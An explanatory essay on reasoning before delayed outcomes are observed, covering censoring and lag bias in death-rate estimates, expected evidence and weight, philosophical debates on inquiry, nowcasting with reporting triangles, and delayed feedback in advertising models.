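# Premature conclusions: how to reason before delayed outcomes are observed

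## What makes a conclusion premature?

A premature conclusion is a judgement made before the evidence for it has had time to appear. The problem arises when a long time passes between an action and its outcome. A surgeon may not learn for years whether an operation prolonged life, and a bank finds out only over the full term of a loan whether the borrower repays. In the meantime, people still have to make judgements from incomplete figures that usually look complete.

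Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients at the start of each month, and 10% of them die exactly two months after treatment. On the last day of month three, an administrator adds up the records and finds 300 patients treated and 10 dead, a death rate of 3.3%. This rate is too low because all ten deaths are among the 100 patients treated in month one. The patients treated in months two and three have not yet reached the two-month point, and 20 of them will die if nothing changes.

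### Lag and incomplete figures

The lag is the time between a cause and the appearance of its outcome in the data. It has three parts: the time the cause takes to have an effect, the time until someone detects the effect, and the time until a report of it reaches the records. The hospital example optimistically assumes that the first part lasts two months and the other two take no time. Suppose instead that the hospital learns of each death three weeks late and a clerk takes another two weeks to enter it. On the last day of month three, the register would then contain no deaths, and the administrator would calculate a death rate of zero for the same treatment.

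The 200 patients of months two and three are pending cases, meaning that the hospital has already counted them but does not yet know their outcomes. It knows only that each patient has lived at least as long as the time since treatment. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that the outcome had not occurred when observation stopped. A censored record still gives a lower bound on survival time, but the administrator counted every pending patient as a survivor. His 3.3% is a crude estimate, which divides the outcomes seen so far by all cases and makes no allowance for pending ones.

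How far a crude estimate falls short depends on the delay distribution F(t), the share of all eventual outcomes that have appeared by time t after the start. For the hospital, F(t) is 0 before two months and 1 from then on. Most real delay distributions climb more gradually, with a few early outcomes, a bulk in the middle and a tail of late ones. A mature cohort is a group of cases followed long enough for nearly all their outcomes to have appeared, so that F(t) is close to 1 for every member. Whether a cohort is mature therefore depends on what one assumes about F. The month-one patients qualify only because the treatment kills nobody after two months. If it caused a second wave of deaths after a year, their 10% would also be too low. An analyst who knows F can often correct a crude estimate, but F usually has to be learned from older cases.

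Lag also hides improvement. Suppose the hospital switches to a harmless treatment at the start of month four. Ten patients from month two still die in month four, and ten from month three die in month five, so monthly deaths won't show the benefit of the switch until month six. Monthly deaths are a lagging indicator, a measure that changes after the thing it is used to track. A leading indicator tends to change before the thing it is used to predict.

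Morgenstern (2024), in *Lessons from the pandemic*, gives two examples from medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials repeatedly declined to act on steep rises in infections because hospital admissions had not yet risen, although the infections made the admissions inevitable. In the second example, 50 patients arrive at an emergency department at once. The first may wait five minutes, and no one can record a three-hour wait until three hours have passed, so a manager who monitors waiting times will call for help hours later than one who monitors arrivals.

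### Three separate faults

When people complain that a conclusion is premature they may mean quite different things, and it helps to keep three faults apart.

The administrator misread the data by ignoring the lag. The records already contained the treatment dates, so he could have looked at the month-one patients separately and found the 10% that same day.

A colleague who does look at them separately gets 10% and announces that the treatment kills one patient in ten. Her reading of the data is sound, but she is more certain than the evidence allows. With ten deaths among 100 patients, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying risk runs from about 5% to about 18%.

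The hospital's board could avoid both of these errors and still go wrong. Suppose it takes 10% as its best estimate, keeps the wide interval in mind, and judges the risk acceptable. On the last day of month three, it commits the hospital to the treatment for good and ends the follow-up of patients, though the outcomes of the month-two patients are due the next morning. If nothing forced the board to decide that day, it would have done better to wait. The value of waiting depends on what would be lost by the delay and what the new results could change, and the board can't determine either from how confident it is.

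This third fault differs in kind from believing too firmly. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* examines whether the rules of rational belief are at bottom rules for conducting inquiry ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry). It argues that norms of inquiry are practical, partly because an irrational belief can promote inquiry. A researcher with an unreasonable faith in a drug may inquire well because of it, running a long trial that her more sober colleagues would never have started. The board inquired badly even though its belief was not too firm.

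A conclusion can have any of the three faults and still be true. Suppose that the month-one patients received a contaminated batch of the drug, and that nobody in the later groups dies. The final toll is then 10 out of 300, so the administrator's 3.3% is correct. His conclusion was still premature, because he had no grounds for counting 200 pending patients as survivors. A conclusion can also be wrong without being premature. If the underlying risk is 10% and the number of deaths varies by chance, about one in seventeen cohorts of 100 patients will have five deaths or fewer. An analyst who waits for such a cohort to mature, and then concludes that the risk is probably near 5%, will be wrong.

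### Foreseeable corrections

At least for people who reason consistently, probability theory rules out defining a premature conclusion as one that later evidence will probably overturn in a direction they can already see. The 3.3% seems to fit that definition, though, since anyone who understands the lag expects it to rise.

Let H be some hypothesis and E some piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

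P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, after looking, with each weighted by the chance of ending up there. Today's probability must therefore equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule that name, and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the same idea, lists its older names, among them the law of total expectation. The same holds for an estimated quantity such as a death rate. Someone who expects to estimate the final rate at 10% once the pending outcomes are in should estimate it at 10% now.

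With admissions and deaths unchanged, the crude estimate rises predictably, from 5% at the end of month four to 8.3% at the end of month twelve. But it is only one count divided by another, and nobody who understands the lag would use it as their estimate of the final rate. If someone who understands the lag still expects, on average, to revise their estimate upwards, they have not yet used all the available evidence.

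The rule constrains only the average, so a person can still predict whether their confidence is more likely to rise or fall. Suppose a pharmacist is 90% sure that a batch of a drug is sound, and that a test next week passes every sound batch and half of the contaminated ones. The chance of a pass is 95%. A pass would raise her probability to about 94.7%, and a failure would lower it to zero. She can therefore be nearly certain that her confidence will rise slightly, but the small chance of a fall to zero keeps the average at 90% (0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.9).

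It follows that a result cannot count in favour of a hypothesis if the opposite result would also have counted in its favour. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their accusers. The accusers took a prisoner's fear as proof of her guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because they believed that witches pretend to be innocent. A hospital director reasons in much the same way when crediting the treatment if few patients die, but insisting that the patients were unusually frail if many do.

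The rule depends on people taking in new evidence correctly. Someone who expects to forget things, or to be talked into a different view, may well foresee a change in their opinion that gives them no reason to revise it now.

### Weight of evidence

A careful estimate, then, has no known direction of error. It can still be premature, because it may rest on very little.

Two probabilities can be equal now but differ in how much new evidence should change them. Suppose extensive testing has established that one coin is fair, while another has never been tossed and nothing is known about how it may be bent or weighted. A reasonable person would give each a probability of one half of landing heads on the next toss. Now suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten. The probability for the fair coin stays at one half, since fair coins sometimes produce this result by chance. For the untested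 coin, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should move to three quarters. Even a single toss would change that person's initial estimate for the untested coin, to two thirds after heads or one third after tails. Those two values average one half, as the rule about expected evidence requires, and the rule allows both large and small changes.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes called the difference between such cases weight. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight, because it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He warned that people can compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. Peden (2018) points out that Keynes wrote of the weight of argument, while "weight of evidence" can also mean how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis or, in law, the balance of evidence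 for guilt or innocence. Here "weight of evidence" means how much evidence a probability rests on, and so how far further evidence is likely to move it.

The second half of that definition owes more to later philosophers. Brian Skyrms used the word "resilience" for how stable a probability remains as one learns more. James Joyce's *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which determines the probability, from its weight, which tends to show in how stable that probability is when new data come in. Resilience is always relative to some class of information. For example, seeing the next toss land heads would raise the probability of heads on that toss to one for either coin.

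Weight in Keynes's sense and resilience usually increase together, but weight can increase while resilience falls. Suppose the owner of the well-tested coin learns that a prankster may have swapped it overnight. She has more evidence than before and still puts the probability of heads at one half, but the next ten tosses could now change her estimate a good deal.

When outcomes are delayed, an estimate can carry less weight than the total number of cases suggests. The hospital has treated 300 patients, but its estimate rests on the 100 whose outcomes are known. If 20 of the next cohort of 100 died, the pooled rate would rise from 10% to 15%. If the hospital had started with 1,000 deaths among 10,000 mature cases, the same 20 deaths would have raised the rate only to about 10.1%. Because no deaths come early in this hospital, the pending patients add no weight until their two months are up.

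### Does settling a question close it?

At some point, people make up their minds about some questions instead of keeping a probability for every one. Philosophers disagree about how this affects the inquiry.

Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, holds that to believe an answer is to settle the question, and that an inquirer is by definition someone for whom the question is still open. In one of her cases about the fictional detective Inspector Morse, an enemy has planted false memories that convince Morse he committed the murder he has been sent to investigate. He visits the scene and interviews witnesses as an investigator would, but only to avoid suspicion. He isn't really inquiring, because he is not trying to find out who did it. Friedman concludes that one ought not to inquire into a question and believe a complete answer to it at the same time.

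High probability does not settle a question in this way. Someone who has tossed four fair coins without looking should be 93.75% confident that they did not all land heads, but can still coherently wonder whether they did. Adding more coins brings the figure as close to 100% as one likes, and wondering remains reasonable. On this view, the hospital's statistician may be very confident that the death rate exceeds 5% and still be inquiring into it. Her inquiry ends when she moves from a high probability to outright belief. Friedman distinguishes being settled from being stable, since tomorrow's news may reopen a settled question. Whether the statistician has closed the question is therefore a separate matter from how much evidence she has.

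Friedman denies that her norm forbids double-checking, although it appears to, and double-checking is the habit one would most want to encourage while outcomes are pending. The norm prohibits only believing an answer while inquiring into the question, so a fully rational double-checker first drops her belief, typically by suspending judgement, and then looks again. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, had already tied suspension closely to inquiry. The account also explains a common intuition about high stakes. A surgeon about to operate ought to check which arm is the correct one, and if she ought to be inquiring, she ought not yet to believe.

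Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, replies that a person can rationally double-check something while knowing it. A student solves an equation, gets x = 15, and puts 15 back into the equation. Biologists who know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain certain dense bodies look for them again with an electron microscope, which works on different physical principles and so guards against different errors. It would be odd to say that the student or the biologists stop knowing while they check. Woodard adds that Friedman's view puts conscientious people at a disadvantage, because they lose their knowledge while they check and careless people keep theirs.

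Ordinary speech provides evidence for both sides. "I know that I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did" sounds confused, which favours Friedman. "I know that I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" sounds fine, and Woodard takes this to show that inquiry requires some openness to improvement but not suspension of judgement. She lists greater confidence, better justification and greater resilience among the benefits a checker may want.

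Others have criticised Friedman's norm for different reasons. *Belief and Settledness* argues that the norm is implausible if "belief" means a standing disposition, and that it is no longer a norm at all if "belief" means a judgement presently before the mind. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, accepts that people may inquire into what they already know but denies that they are then seeking something beyond knowledge, since to double-check is to make sure that one knows.

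Woodard seems to have the stronger case where checking is routine. Friedman can reply that such checkers are really asking a related question, such as whether more evidence exists, but the student with the equation has no other question in mind. The disagreement matters less for delayed outcomes than it may seem, because both philosophers would let the hospital state a death rate of 10% and keep counting. They differ over whether the staff who do the counting may believe that figure in the meantime.

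Neither position implies that people must always check. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people have a duty to check when they get evidence that their own thinking may have been unreliable. A statistician would have such evidence if she found that she had made several mistakes that week. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by David Thorstad reports his argument that people with limited time and attention can rationally decline to look for more evidence.

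An inquiry can also end with its question unanswered. Friedman describes a person as "at rest" with respect to a question when the person has not answered it and is no longer asking it. The hospital would reach this state if its follow-up budget ran out at the end of month three and no one renewed it. The 20 deaths still to come would then go uncounted, even though nobody had believed anything too firmly.

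## How do pending outcomes distort early figures, and can the figures be corrected?

The hospital in the previous section treated the same number of patients every month. In a growing epidemic, new cases rise from week to week, so most of the people on record fell ill recently. If the disease takes weeks to kill, the crude estimate of its death rate can be several times too low. Epidemiologists can correct the figure quite well when they know the delay distribution, but they usually don't know it early in an outbreak of a new disease.

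### The size of the error

Suppose a disease kills 10% of the people known to have it, every death enters the records exactly three weeks after the case did, and total cases double every two weeks. If the records show 8,000 cases today, they showed about 2,830 three weeks ago, and only those 2,830 people have been ill long enough to die. The records therefore contain 283 deaths, so dividing deaths by cases gives a fatality rate of 3.5% instead of 10%.

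The crude estimate is too low by whatever factor the epidemic has grown during the lag. With a three-week lag and cases doubling every two weeks, that factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the error with this same lag and doubling time. If cases doubled every week, the factor would be 8, and if they doubled every four weeks, it would be about 1.7.

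While cases keep doubling at the same pace, the crude estimate stays at 3.5%, which can make it look reliable. Once growth slows, the estimate climbs towards 10%, although the disease has not changed. In February 2020, Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues warned in *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* against reading such a rise as a sign that the virus is becoming more virulent.

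Daily figures can err in the other direction. If cases halve every two weeks, today's deaths come from a day with 2.8 times as many new cases as today. Dividing today's deaths by today's cases then makes a 10% death rate look like 28%. *Novel methods for estimating the instantaneous and overall COVID-19 case fatality risk* points out that this daily ratio would be accurate only if the number of new cases were the same every day.

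### Lags of different lengths

Real patients do not all die after the same number of days. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derived a correction that works for any delay distribution. Let c(s) be the number of new cases on day s and p the true death rate. Of the people who became cases on day s, a share p will die, and by day t a share F(t − s) of those deaths has appeared. Adding up all the days gives the deaths on record:

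D(t) = p × Σ c(s) × F(t − s)

Dividing both sides by the total number of cases, C(t), gives

crude estimate = p × u, where u = Σ c(s) × F(t − s) / C(t)

The factor u is the average of F over all the cases so far, with F evaluated at each case's time since onset. In the hospital, F was 1 for the month-one patients and 0 for the other two groups, so u was one third. Dividing the administrator's 3.3% by one third gives the correct 10%.

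In an epidemic that grows exponentially at rate r, u no longer depends on the date. Deaths that take a time s to appear come from the cases on record a time s ago, and that total was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−rs). Averaging this factor over all the possible lags gives u. The average is easy to calculate if the lags follow an exponential distribution with mean T, which means that someone who is going to die of the disease is equally likely to do so on any given day, however long they have already been ill. Then

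u = ∫ (1/T) e^(−s/T) e^(−rs) ds = 1/(1 + rT)

When cases double every two weeks, r is 0.347 per week. With a mean lag of three weeks, rT is about 1.04 and u is about 0.49, so a true death rate of 10% appears as 4.9%. It appeared as 3.5% when the lag was fixed at three weeks. The mean lag and the growth rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the lag distribution.

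| Lags with a mean of three weeks | u | A true 10% appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Every death after exactly three weeks | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| Half after one week, half after five weeks | 0.44 | 4.4% |
| Exponentially distributed | 0.49 | 4.9% |

The middle row shows why spreading out the lags reduces the error. Moving half of the deaths two weeks earlier doubles the share of them on record, from 35% to 71%, while moving the other half two weeks later only halves their share, from 35% to 18%, so the total on record rises.

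The shape of the delay distribution matters more when an epidemic grows faster. Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, used a growth rate of 0.14 per day for the early epidemic in China, which means cases doubled about every five days. From the first deaths, they estimated a mean of 18.8 days between symptoms and death, with a standard deviation a little under half of that. They fitted a gamma distribution, and with these values it gives a u of about 0.12, so a true fatality rate of 10% would appear as 1.2%. An analyst who used the correct mean and growth rate but assumed exponentially distributed delays would calculate u as 0.28 and correct the 1.2% only to 4.4%.

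### SARS in Hong Kong

Nishiura and colleagues tested their formula on the 2003 outbreak of SARS in Hong Kong, whose final toll was known. Of 1,755 confirmed cases, 302 (17.2%) died. The formula gave 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%) using only the cases and deaths on record up to 27 March, when the outbreak was still growing exponentially.

The result is close, but the test was easier than the task officials faced at the time. The calculation used a mean lag of 35.9 days from the published literature. Analysts could hardly have had that figure in March 2003, a few weeks into an outbreak of a new disease. The test therefore supports the formula when a good value for the lag is available. The interval is also wide, ranging from a disease that kills one patient in ten to one that kills more than one in four. In the first days of the outbreak, the method gave figures that were too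 high.

The same researchers also applied the method to the 2009 influenza pandemic. By 1 May the United States had 399 confirmed cases and two deaths, a crude fatality estimate of 0.50%, which they corrected to 1.23%. By 10 June Canada had 2,978 cases and four deaths, and the correction raised its estimate only from 0.13% to 0.18%. The American estimate rose more because more of the American cases were recent. With so few deaths, the researchers had to assume a delay distribution, and the American estimate was more sensitive to that assumption. When they varied the distribution's mean and spread within a plausible range, the American estimate ran from 0.81% to 4.48% and the Canadian one from 0.16% to 0.22%.

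### Severe cases come to notice first

A different error raises early death rates. People with mild symptoms often stay at home, and those with none don't know they are infected, so the first recorded cases tend to be the sickest. The death rate among known cases is then higher than among everyone infected.

This error and the lag bias the estimate in opposite directions, but they would cancel out only by coincidence. If a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, and a country records every death but only one infection in ten, the death rate among known cases is 10%. With the lag and doubling time of the first example, the crude estimate during the growth phase is 3.5%, which is too low for known cases and too high for infections. When the epidemic ends, the lag no longer affects the estimate, which rises to 10% because the missing infections are still uncounted. The two errors would cancel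 in this example only if the epidemic grew tenfold during the lag, and only while it kept growing at that pace.

An analyst who corrects only for the lag may therefore end up further from the answer. Verity and colleagues' crude estimate of the case fatality ratio in mainland China up to 11 February 2020 was 2.29%. It was 3.67% after they allowed for pending cases, and 1.38% after they also allowed for missed cases and the ages of those affected. (The 3.67% also includes about 30% more cases, which doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, so the lag had a larger effect than the rise from 2.29% suggests.) Their estimate for all infections, including those without symptoms, was 0.66%.

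The number of missed cases has to be estimated from a source other than the case records. Early in 2020, researchers used evacuation flights, because governments tested the passengers whether or not they felt ill. Japan's government flew 565 Japanese residents out of Wuhan, and eight tested positive at first. Kobayashi and colleagues report that researchers used this result to calculate that Wuhan had confirmed only 9.2% of its infections. Five more evacuees then tested positive in quarantine. With 13 infections, and a range of assumptions about how often the test misses the virus and for how many days it can detect it, the estimated share fell to between 0.2% and 3.1%. The same article gives a crude fatality estimate of 2.5% for Hubei province, which rises to 18% when corrected for the lag, with an interval from 11% to 81%. Neither correction was precise enough to estimate their combined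 effect.

The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* provided an independent check. It went into quarantine in February 2020 with 3,711 people aboard, and the authorities tested all of them over the next month. Verity and colleagues calculated from the passengers' ages that 2.8% of those infected would have died by 25 March. Ten of the 712 infected people had died by then, or 1.4%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.6%. Even an estimate carefully corrected for both errors was therefore about twice the observed figure. The researchers suggest that the flight data may have missed some mild infections, or that the passengers may have had better care than most patients.

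### Four remedies

The most reliable way to deal with pending cases is to leave them out and count only the mature cohort. This requires records that link each death to the date that person became a case. The calculation is then simple, but it discards many cases. If the total doubles every two weeks and nearly all deaths appear within six weeks, only one case in eight belongs to the mature cohort. An outbreak with 800 known cases would leave 100 to count, and ten deaths among them would give the same interval as in the hospital, from about 5% to 18%. Those 100 people also fell ill first, before doctors had learned to treat the disease and perhaps before anyone was testing for mild cases.

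Another option is to count only resolved cases, dividing deaths by the sum of deaths and recoveries. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*, an early analysis from Wuhan, did this for patients in hospital. There were four deaths and 25 recoveries as of 21 January 2020, which gave a fatality estimate of 14%, with an interval from 3.9% to 32%.

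Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries gives the right death rate if both outcomes take equally long, because the delay then leaves out the same share of each. With COVID-19, recoveries take longer. Verity and colleagues estimated an average of 17.8 days from first symptoms to death and 24.7 days to discharge from hospital. While cases are rising, the people who have recovered by any date therefore come from an earlier and smaller group of cases than the people who have died. If everyone took exactly the average time, a true death rate of 10% would appear as 13.5% when cases doubled every two weeks and as 22% when they doubled every five days.

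Poor records of recoveries make this worse, because health services have more reason to report a death promptly than a recovery. *A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing* notes that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did not report recoveries. In 68.5% of the countries it compared, the death rate among resolved cases was between one and two times the crude estimate, but in some it was far higher.

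Survival methods use pending cases without assuming how they will end. The standard method, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958, calculates, for each day of illness, the share of patients still under observation who died that day. Multiplying the daily chances of survival gives the chance of surviving the whole illness. A patient who fell ill ten days ago and is still ill contributes ten days of information and then drops out of the calculation.

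If an analyst treats recovered patients as lost to follow-up, the method assumes that they could still die at the same rate as those who remain ill. Epidemiologists therefore treat death and recovery as competing outcomes. They must still estimate how many of the remaining patients will die, and one common version assumes the same proportion as among patients whose outcomes are known. Lipsitch and colleagues warn that such methods are biased when the times to death and to recovery have different distributions, which is the same weakness as before. These methods also need a dated history for each patient. Qu, Lee and Lam (2022), in *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time*, observe that such histories usually exist only for a small number of hospital patients.

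Late reports cause a further problem, because a patient whose death has not yet been reported still counts as alive. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) allows for this by modeling the event and its reporting together. It also shows that a short study limits what any such model can estimate. If the study has followed no patient for more than 30 days, the data may not determine the risk after day 30. The paper therefore borrows part of the model from a related group with longer follow-up, which works only if that part is the same in both groups.

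The remaining remedy is to weight the cases by F(t), as Nishiura's formula does. In the denominator, someone who fell ill long ago counts as a whole case, while someone who fell ill yesterday counts as almost none. The number of deaths is left unchanged. The method needs only daily totals, so health agencies can apply it to a whole country. But it depends on F being correct and the death rate staying constant.

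The death rate from COVID-19 changed over time. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) cites worldwide estimates of 3.6% for the original virus, 2.0% for the Delta variant and 0.7% for Omicron. To test the formula on a changing rate, Qu and colleagues simulated 200-day epidemics with known death rates. In one, the rate rose from about 3% to 10% by day 80 and then fell below 2%. A formula that pools all the cases gives roughly their average death rate, which by day 200 was between 5% and 6%. Neither the crude estimate nor the reweighted one picked up the long decline, so a government relying on them would have missed the effect of a treatment that was reducing deaths.

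Using only recent figures does not reliably avoid this problem. The most common method is to divide today's deaths by the cases of, say, three weeks ago. Goldwasser finds that this lagged ratio is significantly biased, because some of today's deaths come from people who fell ill two weeks ago and others from people who fell ill five weeks ago. Weighting the earlier days by how often each lag occurs is better, but the result is still wrong when severity changes. If Omicron replaced Delta overnight, people with Delta would go on dying for weeks, and the ratio would be a mixture of the two variants' fatality rates.

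Qu and colleagues instead estimate a separate death rate for every day, looking for the series of rates that best explains the observed deaths, with a penalty for differences between one day and the next. In their simulations, the estimates followed the true rate closely even when the assumed mean lag was 10 or 18 days instead of the true 15.4. *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that it was generally more accurate than the ratio methods on COVID-19 data. Such methods can't do much about the last few days of the series, because hardly any of the deaths among people who fell ill this week have happened yet. The estimate for this week therefore rests mainly on the assumption that its death rate is similar to that of the weeks before.

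### Lags measured during growth are too short

Most of these corrections need F, but estimating it from the deaths recorded so far gives lags that are too short when an epidemic is growing. A person who died after one week may belong to last week's large group of cases, but a person who died after six weeks must belong to the much smaller group of six weeks ago. Quick deaths are therefore too common in the records, and some of the slow ones have not happened yet.

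If lags are exponential, the size of the effect can be calculated exactly. Growth scales down the number of observed deaths with lag s by the factor e^(−rs), which leaves another exponential distribution, with mean T/(1 + rT). A true mean of three weeks then looks like 1.47 weeks. An analyst who puts 1.47 weeks into the formula gets a u of 0.66 instead of the correct 0.49, and corrects the crude 4.9% to 7.4%. This is better than no correction but still well short of 10%.

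Early figures can be corrected by giving longer lags more weight, since they are underrepresented while an epidemic is growing. When cases double every two weeks, a death after six weeks has to count eight times as much as an immediate one, so a few slow deaths can dominate the estimate. Verity and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with 24 early deaths from China. They estimated a mean lag of 18.8 days, but the interval ran from 15.7 to 49.7 days because so few deaths could not rule out many slower ones to come. When they added figures from the period when the Chinese epidemic was declining, and the need for the estimate had begun to pass, the mean became 17.8 days and the interval narrowed to between 16.9 and 19.2.

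### Reporting triangles

The part of the lag between a death and its report is easier to measure, because the register will eventually show the dates of both. Statisticians can use the delays in past reports to estimate how many recent deaths are still missing. They call this nowcasting, because it estimates the present rather than the future.

Insurers have the same problem with accidents for which no one has yet filed a claim. Many use the chain ladder method, which *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes alongside similar methods for epidemics. The method starts from a table with one row for each period in which events occurred and one column for each reporting delay. Cells that combine a recent period with a long delay are still empty, so the filled cells form a triangle.

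In the following example, every death enters the register within two weeks, and it is now the end of week 4.

| Week of death | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Reported so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 52 | 36 | 20 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 68 | 52 | – | 120 | 150 |
| 4 | 80 | – | – | 80 | 175 |

Deaths probably rose by about a sixth between weeks 3 and 4, although the reports so far show a fall of a third, from 120 to 80. To complete the table, the analyst uses the growth in earlier weeks' counts to estimate how much the recent counts will grow. Weeks 1 to 3 together had 160 deaths on record at first (40 + 52 + 68) and 280 a week later, a growth factor of 1.75. The combined count for weeks 1 and 2 grew from 160 to 200 in the week after that, a factor of 1.25. Week 3 has only the second step of growth left, so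 its estimated total is 120 × 1.25 = 150. Week 4 has both steps left, so its estimated total is 80 × 1.75 × 1.25 = 175.

This is equivalent to reweighting by F(t). The two factors imply that 46% of deaths appear in the register in the week they occur and 80% within a week. Dividing the 80 deaths of week 4 by 0.46 again gives about 175. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the task as turning the triangle into a square.

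The last row is always the least certain, because each extra report in week 4 would raise the estimate by more than two deaths. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) therefore assigns a probability distribution to every empty cell, which gives a range for each weekly total. The software package baselinenowcast, made for health agencies, uses a slight variation of the chain ladder and bases the width of its ranges on the size of its past errors.

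A change in reporting habits can bias the estimates from any of these methods. If the registry hired more clerks at the start of week 4 and entered 60% of deaths at once, the 80 reports would mean about 133 deaths. The total would have fallen from 150, but the chain ladder would estimate a rise to 175. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), which applied the triangle to COVID-19 deaths, describes models that use the same delay distribution for every week in the period analysed. Such models cannot follow a change like this. The English mpox model used only the most recent days of data so that it could follow changes in reporting, but this left it fewer reports from which to estimate the delays.

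Nowcasts can do well in routine use. During the 2023/24 measles outbreak in England, analysts refitted their nowcasting model every week. *Nowcasting cases and trends during the measles 2023/24 outbreak in England* reports that the model's error score for daily national counts was 42% lower than a baseline model's. Health agencies still use nowcasting less than they could. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues attribute this to complex methods, technical barriers and a lack of suitable documentation.

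Triangles are useful wherever events reach a database late. ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, publishes new data every week, but some events appear only in later releases. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examined ACLED's releases for Africa and found that the delays differ substantially between countries. A difference between two countries' figures for last week may therefore reflect how quickly events are reported rather than how much violence occurred.

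### Customers who have not bought yet

Engineers who train prediction models can make the administrator's mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose an online advertiser trains a model to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, using past clicks labeled by whether the customer bought. Some customers buy weeks after they click, so an engineer who labels every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure will mark many future buyers as non-buyers.

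Pending outcomes can make a model underestimate some products more than others, which can be worse than a general underestimate. Suppose a shop advertises phone cases and sofas, and 10% of the people who click on either advertisement eventually buy. Phone-case buyers decide within an hour, while sofa buyers take three weeks. A model trained on the past week's clicks will predict that no one buys sofas. If the shop then stops advertising sofas, it will also stop collecting the clicks that could have corrected the model.

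Work on this problem in advertising goes back to Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), which Gaikwad's *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) credits as the origin of the applied literature. The usual test data are logs from the advertising company Criteo, with about 16 million clicks and delays of up to 30 days. Because the logs contain the final outcomes, researchers can hide the later purchases, train a model on only what was known at the time, and compare it with a model trained on the final labels.

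Gaikwad did this for waiting periods from 12 hours to 30 days. With short waits, the model that counted clicks with no purchase yet as non-purchases had an AUC about two points lower than the model with the final labels. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, here on a scale of 0 to 100. By 30 days the gap had closed. The two-point gap may understate the harm, because AUC measures only the order in which a model ranks the clicks. A model that halved every predicted chance of a purchase would keep the same AUC, but an advertiser who used its predictions to set bids would bid far too little.

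The remedies from epidemiology also apply here, with some differences. Waiting for a mature cohort means training on month-old clicks, and prices and fashions may have changed since. Counting only resolved cases fails completely, because customers do not report deciding against a sofa, so the only clicks resolved before the 30 days are up are purchases. Reweighting counts each purchase seen so far as more than one. If 40% of purchases happen within a week, each purchase in a set of week-old clicks counts as 2.5. In the Criteo test, reweighting closed part of the gap, but it cannot help with the sofas because there are no sofa purchases yet to reweight.

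A pending click can also be used to estimate the chance of a later purchase. Suppose 10% of customers who click eventually buy, and half of those do so within a week. Out of 100 customers, five will have bought after a week, and five of the other 95 will buy later. A customer who hasn't bought after a week therefore has a 5.3% chance of buying, and an engineer can use that number as a provisional label instead of "no".

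Gaikwad compared these approaches on artificial data in which outcomes became known at different speeds for buyers and non-buyers. Treating pending cases as negative or discarding them produced an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible, even with 6,400 examples. With reweighting or provisional labels, the excess error fell towards zero as the data grew. Provisional labels were more accurate than reweighting at every sample size, but Gaikwad calculated them from the true delay distribution, which an engineer would have to estimate. He leaves open the question of when that estimate would be reliable.

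## What does it show that nothing has gone wrong yet?

A customer who has not bought a sofa a week after clicking on it may still buy one, and a product that has caused no harm after a year may still have a flaw. Seeing no purchase or harm so far makes a sale or a flaw less likely, but how much less depends on how likely it would have been to show up by then.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a probability p that a new type of boiler has a faulty seal, and that a faulty seal leaks by time t with probability F(t). A boiler can reach time t without a leak in two ways. Its seal may be faulty but not yet leaking, which has probability p(1 − F(t)), or its seal may be sound, which has probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pF(t), so

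P(flaw | no leak by time t) = p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

If the initial probability of a flaw, p, is 10%, and F is the probability that a flaw would have caused a failure by now, then seeing no failure lowers the probability of a flaw only to 8.2% at F = 0.2, to 5.3% at F = 0.5 and to 1.1% at F = 0.9. If faulty seals take between eight and twelve years to leak, F is zero for the first eight years, so seven years without a leak leave the probability at 10%.

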